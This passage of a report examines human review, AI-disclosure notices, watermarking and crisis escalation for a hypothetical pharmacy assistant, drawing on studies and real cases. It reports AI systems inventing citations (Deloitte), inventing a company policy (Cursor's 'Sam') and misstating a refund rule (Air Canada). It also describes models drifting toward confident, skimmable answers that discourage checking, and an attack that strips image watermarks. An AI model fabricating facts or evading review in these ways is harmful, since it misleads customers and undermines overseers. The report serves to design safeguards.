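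*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0 percent among the public and 3.9 percent among the cadets. Training may explain some of the difference, though cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment measured only the first kind of error. A pharmacist reading a long, fluent answer is at least as likely to make the second kind.

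Studies of the public probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found the bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence. Many of the others paid online workers, who had an incentive to hurry, to judge matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

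*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports the test closest to R1, a small one in which six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of drafts from a language model. An audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians removed the invention, and the least experienced left it in. That is close to the 85 percent catch rate assumed for the pharmacy, but with only one error and six readers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent.

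Rare errors are harder to find, and reviewers get worse at finding them the longer they look. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes both effects as well documented in people who monitor for a rare signal. A more accurate model can therefore make review harder. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can rise, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI accuracy improves. It also warns about volume. If the pharmacy's error rate halved to 0.5 percent while its dosing questions tripled to 60,000 a day, wrong doses would rise from 200 to 300 a day.

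People also check less when they are in a hurry or think little is at stake, according to participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). One admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing, and some deliberately skipped checks because the task didn't matter to them. A pharmacist near the end of a shift could reasonably decide to skim answers about throat lozenges, but this could cause harm if one of the answers concerns a three-year-old.

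Sometimes the reviewer can't see the error. One cause of R1 is that the system retrieves the leaflet for a stronger syrup. If the screen shows the draft beside that leaflet, the figures match and even a careful pharmacist will approve the wrong dose. *For the record* notes that clinicians may find omissions especially hard to spot because they have to think of something that isn't on the page. For example, an answer may give the right single dose but leave out the daily maximum.

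Reviewers may also disagree about what their job is. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured how much physicians changed AI-written notes before approving them, in the 960 notes for which the vendor reported this. The median change was 9.0 percent of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged. Some of those were presumably correct, and others may have gone unread. The number of edits doesn't show which, so the pharmacy shouldn't use it as a catch rate.

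### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned Deloitte to review a welfare system that automatically penalises jobseekers. According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, the report appeared on July 4, 2025, and its errors came to light in August. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

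Deloitte admitted using AI in a report for the Australian government whose errors included three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$440,000 contract (TechRadar, *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*).

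These errors were much easier to check than a child's dose. Anyone could have found that the papers didn't exist by searching for their titles, but neither the firm nor its client caught the errors before publication. People who review a long report usually check whether its argument is sound, so they can miss a false footnote that doesn't affect the argument.

In emails to Deloitte, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked for "a full review and check of all references, citations and other statements" that went into the corrected version. She also wanted a personal assurance that Deloitte would verify the report before handing it over. The first request is a usable criterion because it lists what the reviewer has to check. The assurance makes someone responsible for the check but doesn't show that anyone did it.

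### Too many chats for a small team

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. It also describes a woman, Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

It isn't realistic to hire enough people to read every message. At ten seconds each, a million messages take almost 2,800 hours to read, or more than 460 people reading for six hours. A small team therefore needs software to select and order the messages it reads. If cases arrive faster than the team can close them, the backlog grows every day, and a team that starts with the oldest cases will reach every case late. For R4, the pharmacy should put the newest and most urgent messages first. It should also measure how long each message waits for a reader, because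 a count of completed reviews could look good even if each review came a week after the customer wrote.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes how the company reviews conversations of users who plan to harm others. Software routes these conversations to a small team that is trained on the company's usage policies and can ban accounts. Any further action, such as calling the police, falls under escalation.

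The work can also injure the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated the outsourced workers who labelled violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. They told him they read 150 to 250 disturbing passages a day, according to Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health*. Counselling was reportedly available, but the workers still suffered lasting effects, so an employer has to reduce the exposure itself. The pharmacy could limit each person to an hour of R4 messages a day, rotate them to other work, and let them decline a case without giving a reason. The one-hour limit is a guess, and the reviewers are the best judges of whether it's too long.

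### What makes review work better

Written criteria come first, since the other improvements depend on them. A reviewer who is asked "Is this answer safe?" tends to give a general impression. For R1, the pharmacist could answer four narrower questions: which product the customer has, how much the child weighs, whether the dose exceeds the leaflet's maximum, and whether the answer states the daily limit. If the customer hasn't given the weight, the pharmacist should send the question back to the customer instead of guessing.

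The screen should then show the evidence for each answer, including the product name from the customer's order, so that a leaflet for the wrong strength stands out. An explanation from the model is a poor substitute for this evidence. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with solving the task alone. Reviewers can check a dose more easily against a highlighted line in the leaflet than by reading three fluent paragraphs about why it is correct.

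It also helps if people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. The pharmacist could enter the maximum dose first, and the software would then show the draft and compare the two numbers. This takes longer for simple cases, so the pharmacy might reserve it for infants and for medicines whose harmful dose is close to the helpful one.

Correcting an answer should take no more effort than approving it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. If the pharmacy's staff can approve an answer with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, they have an incentive to approve.

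Mixing drafts with known errors into the queue shows whether reviewers are paying attention and makes errors less rare. Twenty such drafts a day would take an hour of work. Each of the nine pharmacists would see only about two, far too few to judge anyone on a single day. After 20 days, the team would have seen 400, enough to estimate an 85 percent catch rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The software has to keep these drafts from reaching customers, even if a pharmacist approves them.

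With double review, two pharmacists judge the same answer without seeing each other's decision. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of this kind, in which two paediatricians assessed GPT-4's replies to messages from teenage patients and their families, and a third settled disagreements. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

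Here p₀ is the share of cases where the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share where they would agree by chance, given how often each rejects an answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two pharmacists read the 1,000 doubtful answers. Each rejects 170, of which 153 are wrong and 17 are correct. They both reject 130 answers, both approve 790, and disagree on 80. The observed agreement p₀ is therefore 0.92, the agreement expected by chance pₑ is 0.17² + 0.83² ≈ 0.72, and kappa is about 0.72. The raw figure of 92 percent overstates their consistency because it includes agreement expected by chance. Raw agreement can be almost meaningless in a batch of unsorted answers. If each pharmacist rejects ten out of 1,000 and they never pick the same one, they agree on 98 percent, but kappa is slightly below zero.

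Low agreement usually means the criteria are unclear, and the 80 disputed answers are the best material for rewriting them. Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, for example when two pharmacists rely on the same incorrect leaflet.

Double review would also be a good use of extra staff. With another 50 hours a day, pharmacists could review the next 1,000 answers in the ranking. If those contained ten of the 20 errors that the software had left out, reviewers would stop eight or nine. Using the same hours to read the first 1,000 answers a second time would stop about 23 of the 27 errors that the first reader missed, if the two readers make their mistakes independently. Even if the second reader caught only half of those 27, that would stop more errors than reviewing the next 1,000 answers.

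Review only works if the reviewer can stop the answer, so the software should send nothing until a pharmacist approves it, and managers shouldn't count a rejection as lost output. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in AI-assisted social science, with checkpoints where a person could halt the work. Without these checkpoints, weak study designs and unworkable analyses went forward as finished papers. Reviewers at the checkpoints caught many of these weaknesses earlier or stopped the work, although the system still wasn't fully reliable. The gain was largest on a historical dataset that the public literature seldom discusses. The pharmacy could likewise send its pharmacists more questions about unusual medicines, even when the model's answer sounds confident.

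### AI reviewers as a first pass

A second model could read all 20,000 dosing answers for much less than 167 pharmacists would cost. OpenAI uses AI judges this way to search millions of past conversations for misbehaviour by its models. The judges explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. They found some problems that users apparently couldn't have noticed. OpenAI gives examples of what the judges found, but these can't show how many problems the judges missed.

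*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. The models detected 12.1 percent of the errors when simply asked for a review and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content. With the simple request, neither model noticed any case where the text reversed a trend in the data. Both models are well behind those available in late 2026, so a current system would probably detect more errors, but the effect of the prompt is more likely to carry over. An AI reviewer for R1 should get the same four questions as the pharmacists.

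Its best use is to improve the ranking. Suppose it finds ten of the 20 errors that the software leaves out and adds 200 answers to the queue. The pharmacists then work ten more hours and stop eight or nine more wrong doses. Reading the next 1,000 answers would stop about as many but take five times as much work.

But the AI reviewer shouldn't be able to approve a doubtful answer on its own. If it receives the same leaflet as the first model, it will probably accept the same wrong dose, so the pharmacy should make it look up the product separately. The pharmacy can also limit automation bias by hiding the AI reviewer's verdict until the pharmacists have decided. Models may have a similar bias, and *Trusting the Tool* tests whether models that audit software rely too much on another program's assurances.

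*Flow-by-Flow* makes the more general objection that if a company delegates verification to AI, someone has to check that AI, and the chain of checks ends with an accountable person whose time is limited. At the pharmacy, that person would review far fewer cases than before, but these would be the hardest ones, and the person would never see cases that were mistakenly ranked too low.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how such a system could get worse over time. Tired reviewers approve fluent output quickly. If the developer treats those approvals as successes in later training, the model learns to write confident, easily skimmed answers that discourage checking. The pharmacy would have this problem if it trained its ranking software on every approval, because the 27 wrong doses that pharmacists let through each day would be treated as good answers. It could instead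 train on double-reviewed cases and the known errors, which would give it a smaller set of examples with far fewer mislabeled.

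## Disclosure: telling users that content is AI-generated and what its limits are

In R3, a customer mistakes the assistant for a pharmacist, so even an accurate answer can lead to harm. Suppose a pregnant woman asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take, and the assistant gives the adult maximum from the leaflet. A pharmacist might have asked whether she was pregnant. She doesn't call a pharmacist because she thinks she has just spoken to one.

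### Four kinds of notice

People use "disclosure" for four different things, and each has to reach a different person or program.

| Kind | Risk it addresses | Who has to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the user is talking to an AI | Someone takes software for a person, as in R3 | The user, before relying on the answer |
| A warning that an answer may be wrong | Someone acts on a mistake, as in R1 | The user, at the moment of acting |
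| A visible label on AI-made content | A later viewer takes a generated picture for a photograph | Anyone who comes across the content |
| A machine-readable mark | A platform or investigator can't tell where a file came from | Software, which then has to inform a person |

Machine-readable marks come in two main forms. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, such as tiny changes to an image's pixels. Signed metadata is a record of what made the file, attached to it with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. Its best-known format is Content Credentials.

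A company can provide one of these disclosures and still lack the one it needs. A watermark in the ibuprofen answer wouldn't help the woman who asked, because she can't see it. Even with a notice that she is talking to an AI, she wouldn't know which facts to check.

### Seeing, understanding and acting

A notice reduces harm only if people see it, understand it and then act differently, so the reduction is the product of three shares:

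reduction = (share who see it) × (share of those who understand it) × (share of those who act on it)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 customers a day get answers from a pharmacy's AI, believe a pharmacist is answering, and should speak to a real one. The pharmacy could show them a permanent footer that reads "Answers are generated by AI and may be inaccurate," or it could show a notice with each dosage answer that reads "No pharmacist has checked this dose. If you are pregnant, have kidney disease or take other medicines, tap here to speak to one."

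| Step | Standing footer | Notice with the dosage answer |
|---|---|---|
| See it | 20% | 80% |
| Of those, understand that no pharmacist wrote the answer | 70% | 90% |
| Of those, contact a pharmacist | 25% | 40% |
| Customers who contact a pharmacist | 35 | 288 |

According to the register, disclosure for R3 halves the number of customers who hold the false belief. The footer falls short of that, correcting the belief for 140 of the 1,000 customers. The notice corrects it for 720, well over half, but 712 customers still don't contact a pharmacist, including 432 who now know that they should not rely on the assistant alone. The owner of R3 should therefore record both the 72 percent of customers whose belief the notice corrects and the 29 percent who contact a pharmacist.

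The register already requires a notice under every answer about a medicine, but its position alone doesn't achieve much. If the same grey line follows answers about both lozenges and heart tablets, regular customers will learn to skip it. If the share of customers who see the notice fell from 80 to 40 percent, only 144 customers would call.

The wording of the notice also has to be true. Pharmacists check the 1,000 most doubtful of the day's 20,000 dosing answers, so putting "No pharmacist has checked this dose" on every answer would be false for one in 20. The software should choose the notice for each answer based on its review record.

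An effective notice also gives the pharmacists more work. If 288 customers call, and 2 percent of the other 19,000 people with dosage questions call as well, the pharmacists get 668 calls a day. At five minutes each, the calls take about 56 hours, slightly more than reviewing all the doubtful answers. If the pharmacy doesn't staff the line, customers will wait, give up and go back to the chat.

### What labels change

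Experiments suggest that the last of the three steps is the weakest. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than 90% of participants believed the label they saw, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

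That result is less discouraging for R3 than it looks. A good argument for a policy is equally good whoever wrote it, so participants had little reason to discount it. But the pregnant customer's decision depends on who answered, because only a person would have asked about her circumstances.

Labels on pictures have a greater effect on belief. In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans, using social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Every label tested reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. A platform that wants to slow the spread of a false picture would do better to test a label stating that the picture may mislead.

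In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, each with between 175 and 275 people, in which participants watched a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Warnings weakened the video's influence on judgements of guilt but did not remove it, even among people who believed the warning. Blocking is therefore the better main control for a seriously harmful fake.

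Disclosure can also reduce trust in the discloser. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone who admitted using AI less than someone who kept quiet about it. In one, students' trust in an instructor who admitted using AI for grading was about 16 percent lower. A company that looks only at customer satisfaction will be tempted to make its notice smaller, but the study also found that trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. For R3, the notice is meant to reduce trust somewhat, because those customers trust the assistant too much.

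Unlabelled content raises a different problem, because viewers may take a missing label as a sign that something is genuine. The clearest evidence concerns fact-checking. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and found, among 5,271 participants, that the false headlines without warnings then seemed more accurate. Marking verified headlines as true removed the effect. Whether AI labels have an equally strong effect is less certain, but the arithmetic gives cause for concern. In a 2025 audit, the publication Indicator put 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them. Suppose 40 percent of the pictures in a feed are AI-made. With 30 percent of those labelled, the share of AI pictures among the unlabelled ones is

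(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60) ≈ 32 percent.

A viewer who assumes that the platform catches 90 percent would estimate the share at about 6 percent and trust unlabelled pictures far too much.

### Warnings about a particular answer

A general warning applies to right and wrong answers alike. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimation tasks alone, then showed them advice from a language model. The researchers tested three changes to the advice, one of which was a disclaimer. The changes reduced reliance on bad advice but generally failed to help people rely on the model when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

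A blanket warning could have the same result at the pharmacy. After human review, about 20,000 dosing answers reach customers each day, and 47 of them give a wrong dose. If a warning leads one customer in ten to disregard the answer, about five people avoid a wrong dose and almost 2,000 disregard a correct one. Some of those 2,000 will call a pharmacist or read the leaflet, but others will guess the dose.

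Warnings help more when they vary with the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less and got more questions right. This works only if the system expresses doubt when it is more likely to be wrong. The pharmacy's ranking for human review provides a rough measure of doubt, but a doubtful dose should go to a pharmacist rather than to the father with a warning.

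The warning is more useful when it gives the customer something to check. "This dose is for the 120 mg per 5 ml syrup. Does your bottle show the same strength?" addresses one of the two causes listed under R1, the leaflet for the wrong product. The father can answer in a few seconds by looking at the bottle, which the reviewing pharmacist can't see.

The pharmacy should have its own software add these notices instead of relying on the model to write them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found medical disclaimers in 26.3 percent of language models' answers to health questions in 2022 and in under 1 percent in 2025. A company that relied on its vendor's model for the warning would have lost that safeguard without changing anything itself.

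### Air Canada and Cursor

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. According to its answer, he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

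Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule through the link. The tribunal member found that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should check one part against the other. He also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

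The case didn't depend on whether Moffatt thought the chatbot was human, and a notice that it was software would have left him with the same wrong answer. The link did contain the correct information, but the chatbot's confident answer gave him no reason to open it, so the link didn't protect the airline. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a prominent warning would have protected Air Canada. The airline referred to its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part. Even so, the case suggests that the pharmacy shouldn't count a link to a leaflet with the right dose as a control for R1 if the chat gives a wrong one.

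In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device as a security feature. Sam was an AI system, but the reply was not labelled as AI-generated, and the policy did not exist. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and several users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, blamed the logouts on a change intended to make sessions more secure, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

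The label corrects the impression, given by the name "Sam", that the software was an employee. It also gives a sceptical customer a reason to ask for a person. It doesn't stop another invented policy from reaching customers. For that, Cursor would need something like the checks in R1, such as holding any reply that states a rule until software has found that rule in the company's documents.

### Marks that get lost on the way

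AI-generated text can lose its disclosure when a user copies it. If a customer copies a pharmacy assistant's answer about fever syrup into a group chat for parents, the footer and any metadata are not copied with it, so the other parents see a dose with no source or warning. A watermark in the wording might survive, but it can be detected only if the copied text is long enough.

One method for watermarking text comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then nudges the model towards green. Ordinary text contains about as many green tokens as red ones if the lists are equally long. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, g, among all T tokens and calculates

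z = (2g − T) / √T.

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens contains 70 green ones. Then z is 4, a score that ordinary text reaches by chance about three times in 100,000. If someone rewrites half the answer, the expected number of green tokens falls to about 60 and z falls to 2. A detector with its threshold set at 2 would wrongly flag about 2.3 percent of human texts. The detector would need about 400 tokens of the half-rewritten text to reach a z of 4 again. Sentences about doses are especially hard to watermark because the model has few other ways to write "5 ml".

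In a later study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested whether they could still detect the watermark after people had rewritten the text. At a false positive rate of one in 100,000, they needed about 800 tokens on average, which is several times the length of a typical answer about syrup.

Images have more room than text to hide a watermark, and designers build image watermarks to withstand resizing and compression. They are less resistant to deliberate removal. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) presents an attack that needs neither the key nor access to the detector. The attack cut the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme tested to 43 percent.

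Signed metadata is easy to lose. A screenshot makes a new file without it, and many platforms remove it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. A valid signature is still good evidence of a file's origin, but users can infer very little from its absence, since the file could be a photograph, a screenshot or the output of a tool that never signs its work.

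For the group chat, the pharmacy's most durable option is to write the limits into the answer in ordinary language. If the answer includes the words "For a 12 kg child, using the 120 mg per 5 ml syrup", those limits stay with the dose when the answer is forwarded, unless someone deletes them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Its first duty is to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. This duty falls on the system's provider, which would probably include a pharmacy that offers an assistant under its own name. A separate duty requires visible labels on certain content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) lists deepfakes and AI-generated text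 published on matters of public interest. Article 50 contains no general duty to warn users that an answer may be wrong.

Providers also have to put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, video and audio. The 2026 amendment that postponed the rules for high-risk systems left most of Article 50 unchanged. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* identifies a single extension, which gave generative systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2, 2026 to add the marks. That deadline has passed, so older systems now have to comply too. The Act requires the marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, which matters for short outputs such as a 100-token answer.

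The Commission published its final code of practice on marking and labelling on June 10. The code is voluntary, though in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Separate guidelines on the scope of Article 50 followed on July 20, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

California's rules are spread over several laws. SB 243, which covers companion chatbots and took effect on January 1, 2026, requires operators to give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) points out that the law lets private individuals sue, unlike earlier laws on bots. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it probably doesn't cover the pharmacy. AB 489, also in force since the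 start of 2026, fits R3 more closely. It forbids AI products from using titles or phrases that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice.

A newer law, *AB 1609* (GovBuddy, 2026), covers customer service directly. It was signed on September 28 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. From January 1, 2027, they may not present a customer service chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. During business hours, they must also make a good-faith effort to connect customers who ask for a person within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. A business covered by the state's rules on pharmacist consultations can instead return a call within one business hour. The law thus supports the third step as well as the first two, since a customer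 who learns that no pharmacist is answering needs a way to reach one. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can bring a case.

The California AI Transparency Act covers content that leaves the product. Lawmakers delayed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reported. The act is now in force and applies to makers of generative systems with more than a million monthly users. They must embed hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting their own system's output. According to the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, the tool must cover images, video and audio, so a text assistant like the pharmacy's falls outside this duty. Duties for large online platforms begin on January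 1, 2027, and those for makers of cameras and other recording devices begin in 2028.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announced new laws on September 30 that strengthen the Transparency Act and prohibit the deletion of digital watermarks. The April version of a related bill, described in the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), would bar large platforms from knowingly stripping information about a file's origin when users download it.

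Most of these rules require a clear notice, which the pharmacy could provide with wording that changes few decisions. A law on children's companion chatbots, signed on September 10, goes further (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 1, 2027, it requires repeated notices telling children that they are dealing with AI. Other disclosures must be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". By January 1, 2028, and every two years after that, operators must also test whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features. The pharmacy could run a similar test on R3 by asking customers, after a chat, who they think answered them and what they plan to do next.

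## Escalation: getting a case to someone who can act

A notice about AI helps only the customers who act on it. A customer who writes that they intend to die by suicide (R4) may be unable to look up a number and call it, so the pharmacy has to bring help to them. It needs people who will answer at any hour and a way to find out whether the help arrived.

### Five steps and their owners

Escalation begins with a trigger, which marks the case. Triage sorts it by urgency, and a decision settles what to do and whom to tell. Then somebody makes contact, and somebody confirms that the customer is getting help. The pharmacy might assign the steps for R4 like this, with invented time limits that all run from the customer's message:

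| Step | Owner | Time limit | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the filter flags the message | Head of safety engineering | 10 seconds | Any employee who reads the message can flag it by hand |
| Triage: a trained responder reads the conversation | Responder on duty | 2 minutes | Second responder on the shift |
| Decision: someone chooses whom to contact | Shift lead | 3 minutes | On-call manager for patient safety |
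| Contact: a responder joins the chat or phones | Responder on duty | 5 minutes | Second responder on the shift |
| Confirmation: someone records who has taken over the case | Shift lead | 30 minutes | Head of patient safety |

When an owner misses a time limit, the software should pass the case to the deputy automatically, because an absent owner may not be able to call the deputy.

Companies can easily forget the last step because an email to a mailbox nobody reads looks like a completed contact. For R4, confirmation means that the customer has replied to the responder, or that a named person at a crisis service has accepted the case.

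### Where the chain loses people

The register claims that 81 percent of R4 customers reach a trained person within five minutes. That figure assumed two steps, each of which works nine times in ten. Suppose the pharmacy now measures the steps separately and finds that its filter detects 90 percent of these customers, responders review 80 percent of the detected cases in time, they judge 90 percent of those correctly, and they reach 70 percent of the customers they try to contact. (These figures are invented too.) The share who get help is

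0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.45, or 45 percent.

More than half of the customers get no help from the pharmacy's staff, even though no single step looks terrible. The table shows what happens to 1,000 of them.

| Step | Success rate | Customers left | Lost at this step | Share helped if the step failed half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 90% | 900 | 100 | 48% |
| Reviewed in time | 80% | 720 | 180 | 51% |
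| Judged correctly | 90% | 648 | 72 | 48% |
| Reached | 70% | 454 | 194 | 55% |

Contacting the customer is the weakest step, so halving the failures there helps most. Many of the customers who aren't reached have probably closed the chat by the time a responder joins, so the pharmacy could ask for a phone number as soon as the filter flags the message.

But the weakest step isn't always the best one to improve first, because costs differ. If most late reviews happen at night, one extra night responder might raise timely review from 80 to 95 percent and the final share to 54 percent. Raising the contact rate from 70 to 80 percent would bring the final share only to 52 percent. The owner of R4 should compare how many extra customers each option would help per euro spent.

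Improving one step can also make the next one worse. Suppose the pharmacy lowers the filter's cut-off and detects 95 percent of cases instead of 90, but the extra false alarms lengthen the queue until responders review only 60 percent in time. The share who get help falls from 45 to 36 percent, even though the report on the filter shows an improvement.

A second route that bypasses the queue avoids this problem. The assistant can show a crisis line's number as soon as the filter flags a message. If one in five of the detected customers staff don't reach calls that number, another 89 of the 1,000 get help. That is about as many as the night responder adds, and showing the number costs almost nothing.

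### Whom to tell

Cases should usually go to in-house specialists first, because they are quick to reach and the customer's words stay inside the company. For R5, that means the security team, which can suspend an account within minutes. For R4, a pharmacist can hold back an order of medicine that the customer might use to hurt themselves, which a general chatbot company can't do.

A family member or a crisis service can stay with the person after the chat ends. OpenAI alerts parents when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). Parents can't read the conversations by default, and OpenAI shares only what they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July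 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

For adults, the company has to know whom to call. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) announced a planned feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact in advance. Choosing the contact gives the user's consent and lowers the risk of alerting a relative who is part of the danger. The pharmacy could offer the same choice in its account settings.

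Of the recipients on the list, only police can enter a home or stop an attack, but they can also make a psychiatric crisis deadlier. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) recounts the death of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder who came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025 he told ChatGPT that he intended to provoke police into shooting him. The same day his father, who wanted him psychiatrically evaluated, called the police after an altercation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Because OpenAI didn't make the call, the case can't be used to judge company referrals, but it does show that responders need to know what the person has said about them.

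Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* described OpenAI's policy at the time, under which ChatGPT steered users who wanted to hurt themselves towards help, while reviewers could tell the police about an imminent threat to someone else. For R4, the pharmacy should likewise turn to a crisis service before the police, unless someone's life is in immediate danger.

Regulators can rarely help the customer in the chat, but they can require the company to change the product. A report to them therefore follows a slower timeline and needs a separate owner.

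### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, five students and an educator. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a February 26 letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human review (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI shut the account down but did not refer the case, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

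The trigger and the review therefore worked, at least in that a person looked at the right account, and the dispute is about what the company then decided. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the review team recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that the company's leadership refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this claim. If it is true, better detection would not have helped. A company can guard against that kind of failure by naming the people who may overrule a reviewer and requiring them to record their reasons.

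The ban closed one account but did not stop the attacker from opening another. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, yet it discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave the account to the police. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman, a journalist who had reviewed large parts of both accounts. Follman said OpenAI had not answered when he asked whether its systems ever flagged the second one. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the later failure was in detection or review.

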